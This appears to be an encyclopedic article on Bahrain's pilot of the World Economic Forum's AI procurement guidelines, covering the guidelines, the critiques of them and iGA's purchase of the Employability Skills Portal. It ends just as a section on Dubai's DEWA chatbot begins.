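# Bahrain's pilot of the World Economic Forum's guidelines for government purchases of AI

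## How Bahrain came to test the guidelines

In July 2019 Bahrain agreed to test guidelines on how government bodies should buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The World Economic Forum ("the Forum"), the Geneva organisation that holds an annual meeting in Davos, was writing the guidelines with the UK government and several companies. The trial left one documented purchase, described in three pages of the workbook in the Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), the toolkit that came out of the project. Bahrain's government technology agency, the Information and eGovernment Authority (iGA), bought a portal of labour-market information for job-seekers and educators. Nearly everything else on record about the pilot comes from press releases by the bodies that ran it, or from news reports that repeat those releases.

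### Why buying AI is different

Public procurement is how a government body chooses and contracts a supplier. The central document is often a request for proposal (RFP), in which the buyer states its need and invites suppliers to offer solutions. The buyer scores the offers, signs a contract and checks at delivery that it got what it ordered. This process works well for laptops. It works well enough for a payroll program, because the buyer can test whether the program computes the right deductions, and the program will keep computing them the same way until someone changes the code.

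Most of the AI that governments were buying in 2019 was machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from patterns in data. Its performance depends on that data, which often belongs to the buyer. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise officials not to discuss an AI purchase if no data will be available. A supplier can hardly promise a level of accuracy before seeing the records. If the records leave some people out, or reflect past discrimination, the system is likely to do the same.

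A model that passes its test on delivery day can still get worse later. One that forecasts demand for jobs from last year's records, for example, becomes less accurate as the labour market changes. The guidelines volume of the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) therefore tells buyers to keep testing a model for as long as they use it, and to agree with the supplier beforehand how they will monitor it. The UK government adds that the consequences of an AI system often become clear only during deployment, after the buyer has signed the contract.

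A buyer may also be unable to find out why a system gave a particular answer, because the supplier keeps the workings secret or because the model is too complicated for anyone to trace easily. People call such a system a "black box". A private company may accept one that works, but the Forum argued that governments cannot, because they owe the public an explanation of their decisions. VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019) quoted the Forum's passage on this at length when the first version came out.

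These are differences of degree, since plenty of ordinary software is also closed to inspection and governments had bought bad IT systems for decades before machine learning. The World Economic Forum itself presented AI procurement as building on earlier efforts to improve technology buying.

### How Bahrain ordinarily buys

Bahrain's rules for government purchases come from *Legislative Decree No. (36) of 2002 with Respect to Regulating Government Tenders* (2002). The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's English translation is current to January 2019, six months before the pilot. The default for goods and construction is a public tender, in which the buyer advertises the contract and any qualified supplier may bid. To use another method, such as a tender limited to a few firms or a direct purchase from a single one, the buyer needs a decision from the Tender Board, which oversees government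 tenders. The default for services is a request for proposals, though the Board can allow other methods. The definitions of goods and services don't mention software, so the rule for a custom-built AI system presumably depends on how the buyer classes the contract.

The Board endorses technical specifications, reviews tender documents, opens bids and approves awards. A ministry may handle a purchase of up to 25,000 dinars (about $66,000) by itself, but it must report these purchases to the Board at least every three months. News of Bahrain has reported on a draft law that would double that limit.

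The Tender Board awarded 1,730 tenders worth 1.85 billion dinars in 2019, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. Public tenders made up 70.5% of the total, up from 57% the year before, and direct contracts fell from 18% to 10.3%. The report gives the share of limited tenders as 20.2% in one place and 19.2% in another, but the shares add up to 100% only with 19.2%. iGA accounted for 25 of the awards, worth 7.3 million dinars, so it knew the ordinary system well.

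The decree requires buyers to set precise technical specifications before a public tender, which fits poorly with the Forum's advice to describe a problem and leave the choice of technology open. iGA bought its portal through a separate track for cloud projects, which bypasses traditional tendering, so the documented purchase did not test the guidelines against the public-tender rules.

### From the first announcement to the toolkit

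The World Economic Forum's press list dates its first announcement of the project to 20 September 2018. *Bahrain and UK first in the world to pilot new artificial intelligence* (2019), a release from the Bahrain Economic Development Board (EDB), the country's investment promotion agency, gives the year as 2017, which is almost certainly a mistake. The wording it attributes to the 2017 announcement is nearly the same as that of the 2018 text, which survives in Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum To Develop First Artificial Intelligence Procurement*. In the same EDB release, Murat Sonmez, the head of the Forum centre that ran the project, refers to an announcement made "last year".

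With the September 2018 announcement, the UK became the first country to join and promised to send an official to the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco to help write the guidelines. Work started that November, according to the World Economic Forum's *Project overview*.

On 3 July 2019, EDB and the Forum announced the pilot at the Forum's Annual Meeting of the New Champions in Dalian, China. Bahrain would join the UK in testing the framework and reporting back. The guidelines were still unpublished when Bahrain signed up. The first version, the World Economic Forum's *AI Government Procurement Guidelines* (2019), appeared on 20 September.

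EDB's headline called Bahrain and the UK "first in the world" to pilot such guidelines, but other accounts from the same months give this claim little support. Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019), a trade-press report from the end of September, described the UK alone as the first government to test them. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, saw signs of adoption in the UK, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia, and did not list Bahrain. These accounts do not disprove EDB's claim, since a July promise to run a test may well have come before the others. But the promise does not show when the test took place, and the Bahraini case study gives no start or end date for iGA's purchase.

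The only dated event in Bahrain is a workshop held in Manama, the capital, from 5 to 7 November 2019. The Forum's centre hosted it with the Bahrain Economic Development Board (EDB) and iGA, a month after a four-day workshop on the guidelines in Dubai. EDB's *Bahrain Readies for $320BN Middle East AI Boom with WEF Future Tech* describes the participants as government stakeholders, entrepreneurs and experts. EDB did not say how many people attended or which ministries were present. The sessions were meant to gather evidence and feedback on the guidelines and to draw up a roadmap for AI procurement within the Bahraini government. EDB's release describes both tasks in the past tense, although it is dated 6 November, a day before the workshop ended, and it does not describe the roadmap's contents. Press coverage added little. The National, an Emirati newspaper, carried the same quotations but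 attributed the $320 billion forecast in EDB's headline to KPMG, whereas EDB had attributed it to PwC.

The Forum launched the finished toolkit on 8 June 2020. In its press release, the World Economic Forum (2020) said it had worked with more than 150 people and with 15 countries besides the UK. It described trials in British departments and at Dubai's electricity and water utility but did not mention Bahrain. The guidelines volume names the UK, the UAE and Colombia as pilot countries and refers to the rest only as "other partner governments". The Bahraini case appears in the workbook, as the fourth of five. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) later listed Bahrain with the UK, the UAE and India among the places where pilots and use cases had taken place since the toolkit's publication. That timing is inexact at least for Bahrain, whose case was already in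 the toolkit.

### Who took part and what they wanted

Most of the writing took place at the Forum's centre, which develops and tests rules for new technologies and takes in fellows from governments and companies. The Forum credits five lead authors. Sabine Gerdon was on secondment from the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Eddan Katz led the project for the Forum. Julián Torres Santeli came from the AI practice of Deloitte Canada, a consulting and accounting firm, and Gordon Morrison ran government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Splunk, which makes data-analysis software. Emilie LeGrand was a student fellow from McGill University. The acknowledgements thank three Bahrainis, among others, for their insights: Nada Al-Saeed, a data policy fellow whom EDB had sent to the Forum; Maha Mofeez, EDB's chief corporate officer; and Khalid Al Mutawa, a director at iGA.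 They do not show what each person contributed.

Two of the five lead authors came from companies that sell to governments. Salesforce, a business software company, also supplied a fellow and helped to design the 2019 version. The companies had a conflict of interest, but they were open about their interest. At the toolkit's launch, a Deloitte partner described the firm as a "trusted AI advisor to governments around the world", and Splunk's adviser expected the guidance to help governments transform their services with AI. Splunk also contributed a workbook chapter on adding AI to a system that a government already has from an existing supplier, which is a sale that a company like Splunk would hope to make. The guidelines argue that sensible rules can overcome official reluctance and open new markets. But they also tell buyers to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to demand open licensing,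 which no supplier would recommend out of self-interest.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's head of AI, made the case for focusing on procurement in the 2018 announcement, arguing that governments buy so much that their standards can spread to products sold elsewhere. Sonmez said in Dalian that Bahrain's decision showed the centre's network could scale up new ways of governing technology. British ministers gave public trust in AI and national standing as their reasons. Margot James, the digital minister in 2018, spoke of the UK's history of shaping international rules.

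The Bahrain Economic Development Board (EDB) has the job of attracting investment, and its reasons for the pilot should be read with that in mind. Khalid Al Rumaihi, then its chief executive, said that AI needed a robust framework and that the project would build knowledge other governments could use. EDB then described Bahrain's trial zone for financial technology firms, its 5G network and its rules on crypto-assets. These have little to do with how a ministry buys software, but a good deal to do with presenting Bahrain as the Middle East's "testbed" for new technology, a term EDB used twice in the release.

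iGA had a more practical stake, because it would have to do the buying. Its chief executive, Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, pointed in July to Bahrain's digital services and data protection law, in remarks that appear in Startup Bahrain's *World Economic Forum selects Bahrain and UK as a testbed* (2019). By the Manama workshop he was talking about know-how: the guidelines were a chance to learn how to acquire and deploy AI. He also said that the Forum had "looked to Bahrain" for a partner, whereas Sonmez spoke of Bahrain's decision to take part. Which side approached the other is unclear.

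### Three sets of guidelines

The project and its offshoots produced three documents with very similar titles, and it is easy to take one for another.

- The Forum's guidelines are the text that Bahrain agreed to test. They came out in September 2019 and again, revised, in the June 2020 toolkit. They consist of ten recommendations for any government.
- The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, grew out of the same project. The Office for AI wrote them with the Forum's centre and British procurement bodies, mainly for central government departments, and they assume a working knowledge of UK procurement rules. They too have ten points, but a different ten. Avoiding black-box algorithms and vendor lock-in, for instance, is a point of its own, while the Forum deals with lock-in under fair competition between suppliers.
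- The Bahrain AI Procurement Guidelines are a separate 20-page document for Bahrain's own public sector, which the government developed with the Forum. They are available from the national portal, on the Government of Bahrain's *Artificial intelligence* page, last updated in October 2023.

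## What the guidelines ask of a government buyer

The World Economic Forum wrote the ten guidelines for an agency that already suspects AI could solve one of its problems. They roughly follow the order of a purchase, from the first description of the problem to the years after delivery.

### The ten guidelines

Under guideline 1, the buyer describes a problem and leaves the solution to the bidders. For example, a benefits agency would write that claims take six weeks to process rather than ask for a neural network. The buyer should also choose a procedure that lets it try products before committing to one. The Forum's model is the UK's GovTech Catalyst, in which five companies get up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks and the best two get up to £500,000 each to develop a product over a year.

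There is some evidence that this way of buying works. *Case studies*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that helps governments buy better, describes a US health agency that hired a contractor to solve problems under an open-ended contract. The contractor could later use AI capabilities that had not existed when the agency drafted its request for proposals. However, this is one success, reported by an organization that recommends this approach.

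Under Guideline 2, the buyer writes down what the public should gain, and what would count as failure, before issuing the RFP. It also makes a first assessment of risks, covering who the system will affect, what errors or biases are likely and how to limit them. An official with decision-making power is responsible for those risks and decides whether to go ahead. In the RFP, the buyer explains why AI seems relevant, but it should accept a better solution without AI if a bidder offers one. Sanchez-Graells doubted that a buyer could turn "public benefit" into a criterion for scoring bids under EU rules, and suggested keeping the right to cancel the project at little cost.

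For guideline 3, the buyer reads the national AI strategy and talks to agencies that have tried to buy something similar, including those that failed. For guideline 4, it reviews the relevant law, such as privacy and freedom-of-information rules, and cites it in the RFP. Sanchez-Graells saw little sense in this, because a law binds the supplier whether or not the RFP mentions it. He also thought an agency could not identify every rule that applies to bidders from other countries.

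Guidelines 5 and 6 concern data. The buyer first finds out what data the project needs, who controls it and whether bidders may see it. If the buyer shares a sensitive dataset, it can release a representative sample, set a deletion date and require the bidder to confirm the deletion in writing. The RFP also discloses the data's known faults, such as missing values or groups with too few records, and bidders explain how they would deal with them. The contract should give the buyer access to the data that the system uses and produces, which it needs to check or correct the results. Sanchez-Graells considered the data advice the strongest part of the guidelines, but he doubted that most public bodies knew their data well enough to follow it.

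Under guideline 7, the buyer puts together a team with knowledge of the policy area, machine learning, data engineering, procurement, ethics and human rights. The team helps score the bids. It is also needed while the system is being built, because developers make choices with ethical consequences during that work, and the Forum doesn't want to leave those choices to the supplier alone.

Guideline 8 deals with accountability. The buyer asks for documentation of the training data, the known biases and the variables that contribute most to a result, and may require the supplier to accept independent audits. According to the workbook's checklist, the buyer should also use the RFP to ask for a way for people to appeal decisions made with AI.

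Under Guideline 9, the buyer should keep testing a model after delivery and agree with the supplier how often to update it. The supplier should train the buyer's staff and leave documentation good enough for someone else to maintain and audit the system. Bidders should also describe earlier projects in which they followed ethical practices, with client references. Sanchez-Graells wanted the Forum to delete this request from the 2019 version because it favours established firms, but it is still in the 2020 text.

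The request is also hard to reconcile with guideline 10, which is about keeping the competition open. Under this guideline, the buyer approaches many kinds of suppliers, including start-ups and universities, and talks to them before writing the RFP. To avoid dependence on one vendor, it asks for open standards and royalty-free licences, and it settles who will own an algorithm trained on its data. In practice, a buyer has to start on this last guideline near the beginning and needs the team from guideline 7 even earlier.

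### The workbook's three tools

The World Economic Forum concedes on its *Workbook* page that the guidelines often state what to do but offer "limited guidance on how to exactly do this". The workbook is meant to fill that gap with a checklist for each guideline and three tools that work together.

The risk assessment consists of eight nominally yes-or-no questions about the planned system. A table links the answers to 29 sample requirements for the RFP, in ten groups: purpose, consent and control, privacy and cybersecurity, ethics, explainability, drift (a model's gradual departure from its intended purpose), interoperability, checks on existing products, lifecycle management, and skills. The World Economic Forum also lists 71 points to look for in suppliers' answers.

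The third tool is a matrix that helps the buyer choose a type of product. One side shows where the data may be kept, and the other how much the buyer needs to know about the processing. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| | Processing must be completely transparent | Key elements must be explainable | No need to know the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data must stay on government infrastructure** | Custom or open-source software | Custom or open-source software with commercial components | Off-the-shelf commercial product |
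| **Some data can go outside** | Custom or open-source software | Custom or open-source software with commercial or cloud-platform components | Mix of commercial products and cloud platforms |
| **Data can be hosted outside** | Custom or open-source software on rented, managed servers | Custom or open-source software with commercial or cloud-platform components | Software as a service, which the supplier runs and the buyer reaches online, or a managed cloud platform |

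A buyer may also choose a product from a cell above or to the left of its own, but the Forum warns that this makes the project more likely to go wrong.

### An example: screening benefit claims

Suppose a labour ministry wants a tool that reads unemployment-benefit claims and flags those that a caseworker should check. The workbook's checklist includes the risk that such a system could wrongly deny the benefit to eligible people. The claims contain identity numbers and bank details, and the ministry has decided to keep them on its own servers. Its older records are patchy, it employs no data scientists, and it doesn't want the supplier to add outside information such as credit records.

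| Question | Answer | What the answer adds to the RFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this an area of public interest? | Yes | More weight on how the tool addresses the problem (1.1) |
| 2. Is the data personal or sensitive? | Yes | How the supplier ensures its developers take ethics seriously (4.4) |
| 3. Is outside hosting acceptable? | No | Nothing |
| 4. Must the ministry understand the processing? | Yes | Existing or custom product, techniques, fit with the available data, standards, architecture (1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 7.1, 8.1) |
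| 5. Must a human validate the results? | Yes | Nothing |
| 6. Can the ministry judge performance itself? | No | Earlier uses, bias tests over time, outside audits, audit trail, the team's competence (3.4, 4.5, 5.2, 5.3, 10.1) |
| 7. Is the data of good quality? | No | The data's limitations (4.1), already on the list |
| 8. May the supplier add outside data? | No | Nothing |

The workbook lists 14 requirements as essential regardless of how a buyer answers its questions. They include the level of human decision-making at critical points (2.3) and the supplier's approach to reducing bias (4.3). The ministry's answers make 11 more essential, for a total of 25 out of 29.

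The remaining four requirements are surprising omissions for a benefits system. Under them, the supplier must show that it has considered consent and the legal implications (2.1), its approach to privacy and cybersecurity (3.1), the threats to the system (3.2), and how it will make the outputs explainable (5.1). The first three are left out because the ministry gave the cautious answers about hosting and outside data, but a supplier can mishandle identity numbers even on the ministry's own servers. None of the possible answers to the eight questions triggers the explainability requirement, which looks like an oversight.

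The workbook shows other signs of haste. It prints requirement 4.5 as 5.5 and 6.1 as 6.6, and it repeats a question about drift word for word in two groups. The World Economic Forum warns that requirements outside the table may also be essential, so a careful buyer would restore the four omitted requirements, but an inexperienced buyer, for whom such a table is most useful, might not.

The ministry belongs in the top row of the matrix, but its column is less clear. The Forum tells buyers to consider their answers to questions 4, 5 and 6 without explaining how those answers determine which of the three columns applies. If caseworkers need only the main reasons for a flag, the middle column applies, and the ministry should look for custom or open-source software with some commercial components. If the ministry wants complete transparency, it has to use software without commercial components.

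Either way it needs custom work, which the workbook describes as more achievable for organisations with strong data-science skills. The ministry has no such skills, so the sensitivity of its data points it towards the kind of project it is least able to manage. It would have to bring in outside experts or borrow them from another agency.

### No pass marks and nobody to check

A ministry could go through all of this, get poor answers and still buy the system. The guidelines are voluntary. They set no maximum error rate and no minimum score for proceeding, and they do not provide for a body to check whether buyers followed them. The World Economic Forum says its list of risk factors does not show whether a project is more or less risky. The Forum refers buyers to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a senior official to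 sign off on an impact assessment.

The Forum has no authority over governments, so it could not have imposed such rules. The criticism applies more to a government that adopts the guidelines without adding its own thresholds and oversight.

It is unclear whether an ordinary procurement official can use the guidelines. Sanchez-Graells called them "an issue-spotting instrument" and advised other governments to wait before adopting them. He was writing about the 2019 version. The workbook has since provided wording that a buyer can copy, which addresses part of his complaint.

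Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, examined the finished toolkit alongside the Canadian directive and found that using the toolkit still takes an AI expert. They compared the checklists to the ones pilots use, which make flying safer but don't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They also had a Harvard research group look for ways to comply with the Forum's text while defeating its purpose, and most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could avoid explaining its algorithm by claiming it was too complex. An expert would know that a simpler model often does as well, but a procurement official might accept the excuse.

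This was a brainstorming exercise by specialists, so it shows what a vendor could do, not how often vendors do it. The workbook also addresses one problem better than the critique suggests. Zick and colleagues warn that a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still discriminate, if its mistakes hurt one group and favour the other. In the invented example, one group's errors might be wrongful denials and the other's wrongful payments. The workbook tells buyers to look for differences in error rates between groups, which could reveal this, though ministry staff would still have to know how to interpret them. Zick and colleagues also found that neither the Forum nor Canada prescribes specific metrics or schedules for monitoring after the purchase.

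They also describe AI purchases that never go through a checklist. One official told them about a case-management system for welfare claims in which AI decided the order of the cases. Nobody had thought of AI when the procurement began, so the AI rules did not apply. The Forum makes this more likely by advising buyers in Guideline 1 to leave the technology open, because the guidelines as a whole apply only once a buyer thinks that AI could be the solution. Bahrain's portal also began without AI in mind. A simple fix would be to ask in every software RFP whether the product contains AI.

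Small purchases can also avoid the full procurement process. Zick and colleagues mention a city that used cameras and AI to record parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood, under a contract too small to require that process. Systems that a government builds itself involve no purchase, which was an obstacle in Brazil.

### Buying a general-purpose model as a service

In 2020 the Forum mostly had in mind suppliers that build a model for one agency or adapt one to its data. Much of today's buying is simpler. The Open Contracting Partnership spoke to more than 50 practitioners and experts, mainly in the United States and Europe, for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025). It found that public bodies were mostly buying off-the-shelf licences for things like writing assistants, often through software platforms they already used and increasingly through a central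 agency. Some AI arrived without any purchase, as a free pilot or a new feature in an existing product. Spending is still large. The Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) reports that British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending.

The workbook's guidance on training data doesn't suit products built on general-purpose language models. Under that guidance, buyers should seek access to all the training data or, where that isn't feasible, to a representative sample. A company that trains a model on a ministry's claims can provide this easily. The supplier of a general-purpose language model will almost certainly refuse to hand over the enormous collection of text used to train it. The ministry would also learn very little from a representative sample of that text about how the model treats a benefit claim.

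The guidelines accept that the seller of a hosted or off-the-shelf product may be unwilling or unable to share everything. The seller must then give a specific reason, and it can't cite the secrecy of its training data to justify withholding the model's outputs. With those outputs, a ministry can still test the model on its own cases and record the results without seeing the training data.

Under Guideline 10, the buyer should be able to reverse-engineer a system that becomes obsolete, so that the buyer can maintain it without the vendor. An agency that rents access to a model over the internet has no copy of it to reverse-engineer. According to the workbook, the supplier should also discuss retraining with the buyer, but the supplier of a shared model usually updates it for all its customers at once.

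This mismatch does little harm for the benefits tool. The matrix allows software as a service only where the data can be shared externally and nobody needs to know how the system processes it, so the ministry would already have ruled out that option. The mismatch causes more trouble with everyday office tools. A writing assistant looks harmless when the government buys it, so a proportionate assessment would approve it with few questions, but a caseworker might later use it to summarise claims. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, cite research in which government staff used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT to help decide child welfare cases. An assessment made at purchase won't cover such uses unless someone repeats it when the use changes.

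The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI*, a guide based on the same interviews, starts from how governments buy now and separates off-the-shelf products from those that a supplier customises or builds. The Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises agencies buying an off-the-shelf product to compare the vendor's standard licence with their needs and see what is missing, because only a customised or purpose-built product lets the buyer write its own requirements into the contract. The guide also warns that unrealistic demands for transparency can make negotiations drag on or fail.

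The Open Contracting Partnership's *Evaluation tips* ask for clarity about where training data came from and how the vendor governs it. This request is more modest than the Forum's, and a vendor might actually meet it. Its *Key questions to ask* cover matters missing from the 2020 workbook, such as safeguards against hallucination (confident but false output) and control over prompt versions. A separate annex gives sample requirements for generative AI bought through cloud providers.

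Both guides aim to avoid dependence on one vendor. The Forum leans towards open licences and ownership, whereas a handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (July 2026) concentrates on the right to leave, with open interfaces, full access to data and help with the transition. The handout also advises paying only for functions that have passed their tests. These terms are easier to get from a company that won't give up its intellectual property.

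The Open Contracting Partnership's newer guide also has a gap: it gives the least scrutiny to off-the-shelf systems, which are the most common kind of purchase. The Partnership says that its questions are most relevant to custom-built systems, and that buying off the shelf is mostly a matter of licences and access. But the central agency that negotiates such a licence may be choosing a tool for the whole government.

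### Can procurement govern AI?

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanchez-Graells extended his criticism to British policy. He argued that the UK was trying to regulate the public sector's use of AI "by contract" and called this a "regulatory hallucination", a plausible but wrong answer held with confidence. The objection also matters for the Forum's guidelines, because a government that relies on contracts to control AI needs buyers who know what to demand and have the bargaining power to get it.

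Johnson and colleagues found that American cities often lack both. They interviewed 19 employees who work on technology purchasing or governance in seven cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. Vendors knew far more about the products than the cities did, and the cities had trouble getting more information from them. Staff could also acquire free or cheap tools without the usual checks. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. A national agency that buys for a whole government may be in a stronger position.

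Johnson and colleagues also note that very little research examines whether AI procurement guides help the officials who use them. As a result, neither the Forum nor the critics can show whether the guidelines work.

From the start, the World Economic Forum has advised buyers not to apply every guideline to every purchase. It tells them to assess the risk first and keep their demands proportionate, partly because heavy requirements would drive away small suppliers. A spam filter needs little attention, while a system used in social services needs testing, ethical review and very clear rules. The Forum also describes the toolkit as a "living document" that each government should compare with its own procedures, adapt and try out.

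Letting buyers drop some requirements is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines are too demanding, since a buyer has no good reason to require an independent audit of a spam filter. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about expertise, because deciding which requirements to drop also takes expertise. An official in charge of AI procurement told Zick and colleagues that the most common question to the official's office was whether a system was risky enough for the rules to apply.

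## Bahrain's documented purchase, compared with the British and Emirati trials

Students in Bahrain have traditionally chosen academic degrees that lead to white-collar jobs, whether or not employers in those fields need people. The World Economic Forum attributed this to social expectations and the lack of an authoritative source of labour-market information. Tamkeen, the government's Labour Fund, which supports training and private-sector employment, decided with iGA and other public bodies to provide this information through the Employability Skills Portal. Job-seekers would use it to choose a career, and colleges to match their courses to demand.

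The portal had to clean and combine data from several sources, find correlations and predict trends. The Forum reports that iGA did not ask for AI at the start, though these tasks seem suited to machine learning. It saw a use for AI, in predictive analytics, only after talking to vendors and evaluating their first proofs of concept (small working versions built to show whether a product can meet the need).

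### How iGA chose a vendor

Because the portal would run in the cloud, iGA could use its accelerated cloud track, which bypasses ordinary tendering. Projects on this track use money reserved for cloud technology and vendors from a pre-approved list. Vendors qualify through their in-house knowledge, links with global technology companies and financial strength. The track fits iGA's wider policy of encouraging ministries to make cloud services a primary part of their IT planning and procurement.

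The purchase then went through these steps, according to the World Economic Forum:

1. Several vendors built a first proof of concept free of charge.
2. Future users of the portal and iGA's technical team tried out the results, and the vendors revised them until the testers were reasonably satisfied.
3. iGA scored each proof of concept on the users' evaluation and on price. Most of the weight went to achieving the expected results and meeting users' needs.
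4. The vendor with the highest score built a complete proof of concept, and iGA covered the cost.
5. If this version fell short, iGA would turn to the vendor with the next-highest score, and so on until one was good enough to win the contract.

The "iterating phase", which may cover both rounds or only the second, took about two months. iGA would own the finished product, and its technical staff took part from the start so that they could take it over. They also met the vendors every week to learn about AI.

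This method has advantages over choosing from written bids, because iGA could see a working product before committing and had a fallback if its first choice failed.

### Safeguards for the data

Vendors had to comply with Bahrain's data protection law, which covers only personal data. The portal also needed other data from many government bodies, and Bahrain had no rules for sharing it. iGA therefore set up a task force of senior managers from each organisation involved. The managers agreed on how to use and transfer the unregulated data, and vendors could ask them about gaps and biases in each dataset and adapt their models accordingly. This arrangement is probably the most useful part of the case for other governments, since the people who collect a dataset tend to know its faults best.

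iGA also hired an outside legal consultant to assess whether the planned use of each dataset could create legal or ethical problems.

For the proofs of concept, the vendors trained their models on data covering the entire population. Personal information was masked with synthetic data, artificial records that preserved the real aggregate results. Vendors could access the data only through temporary iGA accounts. The Forum does not mention any test of whether someone could trace the masked records back to real people. This matters because Bahrain is so small that some combinations of age, degree and occupation fit only a handful of people.

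The winning vendor also had to describe its model in non-technical language, but only for internal users. The Forum does not mention a version for the students and job-seekers who would act on the predictions.

### The Forum's verdict on the purchase

The World Economic Forum counted six of its recommendations as successfully implemented and two as harder to implement:

| Recommendation | Verdict | Reason given |
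|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem, not the solution | Met | iGA defined an outcome and left the technology open |
| Assess AI risks and impacts before the purchase | Met | The consultant identified possible biases and ways to reduce them |
| Review the relevant law | Met | iGA told vendors which rules applied and looked for gaps in them |
| Set up data governance from the start | Met | The task force agreed on practices for unregulated data |
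| Point out the limits of the data | Met | Vendors learned about the faults from the data providers |
| Get training and knowledge from the supplier | Met | iGA staff took part throughout |
| Create fair competition | Harder | The list of approved vendors was incomplete |
| Use innovative purchasing methods | Harder | Approvals for paying for the second proof of concept were slow |

The verdict on the impact assessment is the hardest to accept. In its narrative, the Forum says the consultant assessed "the use of data before starting the project", when AI was not yet part of the plan. In the verdict, it describes the same work as an assessment of the use of AI. The consultant may have returned after the first proofs of concept, or may have considered prediction in general terms from the beginning, but the Forum mentions neither. Under the guideline, buyers should also revisit the assessment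 at decision points. Choosing to use AI was clearly a decision point, but there is no sign that anybody revisited the assessment then.

The Forum is more critical on competition, but its only criticism is that the vendor list was unfinished. It says work was under way to add new, innovative vendors. A longer list would help, but a start-up may still struggle to show financial strength and links with global technology companies.

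The unpaid first round is a further obstacle for small firms. A large firm can absorb the cost of building a prototype and revising it for several weeks, but a small one may decide that the chance of a contract doesn't justify the expense. The UK's GovTech Catalyst, which the Forum cites as a model, pays all five companies in its first round. The Forum did not report how many vendors took part in Bahrain or whether any declined, so the effect of the unpaid round is unknown.

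Paying for the second round caused the delay in approvals. iGA planned to solve this by giving the track lump-sum funds to allocate as needed, which would also make it easier to pay for first rounds if iGA wanted to.

The verdict leaves out three of the ten guidelines: learning from government strategies and earlier projects, working in a multidisciplinary team, and accountability. It also does not mention testing the model after delivery.

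### What happened to the portal

The Forum gave no dates for the purchase, but other sources narrow them down. iGA (2019) announced on 3 November 2019 that it had signed an agreement with Tamkeen to develop the portal and would build a cloud-based system with data from seven government bodies. The Manama workshop began two days later.

The purchase therefore most likely took place in the seven months between the agreement and the toolkit's publication in June 2020, but the first proofs of concept may have come earlier. iGA reportedly saw a use for AI only after trying the first prototypes, yet its chief executive, Al Qaed, already linked the agreement to speeding up the government's adoption of AI when he signed it. He may have been speaking in general terms.

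Neither the Forum nor the public bodies that later reported on the portal named the winning vendor or the price.

The purchase may have been quick, but the project was not:

- In July 2021 the labour ministry was still supplying data, and iGA was preparing the indicators. The Ministry of Labour and Social Development's *MLSD Minister Discusses with CEO of Information and eGovernment Authority the Latest* (2021) quotes Al Qaed as saying that the portal would rely on AI.
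- In July 2022 the labour market regulator, LMRA (2022), announced a launch for the third quarter of that year, with funding from Tamkeen.
- The launch came on 15 December 2024, as reported in OGN News' *Tamkeen launches Skills Bahrain, Employability Skills Portal* (2024). That was more than two years after the announced date and just over five years after the agreement.

None of these sources explains the delay. Data sharing is a plausible cause, since the task force had to deal with a lack of rules. The number of data providers also grew from seven in the 2019 announcement to twelve at the launch.

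Startup Bahrain's *Skills Bahrain and iGA Unveil the Employability Skills Portal* (2024) describes the portal as a set of dashboards. Users can look up how many people work in each sector by age group, compare occupations and average wages, and see how many students enrol in and graduate from each field. The portal also has a guide to university programmes. Its first phase concentrates on the private sector.

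GDN Online's *New skills portal set to boost employability* adds that the main page showed figures from the fourth quarter of 2023, then about a year old. Users could also browse more than 13,000 skills and areas of knowledge, and iGA planned to add personal profiles and CVs.

These descriptions do not mention a forecast, even though prediction was the project's reason for using AI. The portal's information on skills in demand comes from research by Skills Bahrain, a Tamkeen initiative. LMRA had said in 2022 that the platform used AI, and an iGA official mentioned AI again at the launch, but only as part of the agency's wider commitment to technology. The portal may use machine learning in ways that users do not see, for instance to clean data. Alternatively, the predictive model may have been dropped or postponed, in which case the Forum's case study describes the purchase of an AI system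 that the public never got to use.

The portal seems to be in use. Skills Bahrain presented it to 100 school career counsellors, according to Startup Bahrain's *Skills Bahrain and the Ministry of Education held a workshop*. The national government website, Bahrain.bh, still lists it among the government's employment services on *Employment and Retirement*, a page last updated in December 2025. Neither source gives visitor numbers or evidence that the portal has changed anyone's choice of degree.

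Tamkeen had tried this before. *Completion of the project "Employability and Skills Portal"* describes a system of almost the same name that Teched, a consulting company, built for Tamkeen between January 2015 and March 2017 as a subcontractor of the British firm Tribal Group. It was also meant to inform students, parents, employers and officials about the labour market and to forecast future skills needs.

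Teched's account does not show whether the earlier system ever opened to the public or how long it lasted, but it casts doubt on iGA's 2019 description of the new portal as the first of its kind in the kingdom. The Forum's case study leaves out the earlier project, which is a serious omission. The guidelines advise buyers to learn from earlier projects, and this one was very similar, was for the same organisation, and had ended less than three years before the new agreement. Explaining what went wrong with it, or why Tamkeen needed another, might have been more useful to other governments than most of the verdict.

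### Dubai's chatbot for managers

The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) wanted to give its senior managers faster access to performance reports, which were spread over several platforms and sometimes took a long time to prepare. It already had a customer chatbot, Rammas, and decided to buy something similar for managers.

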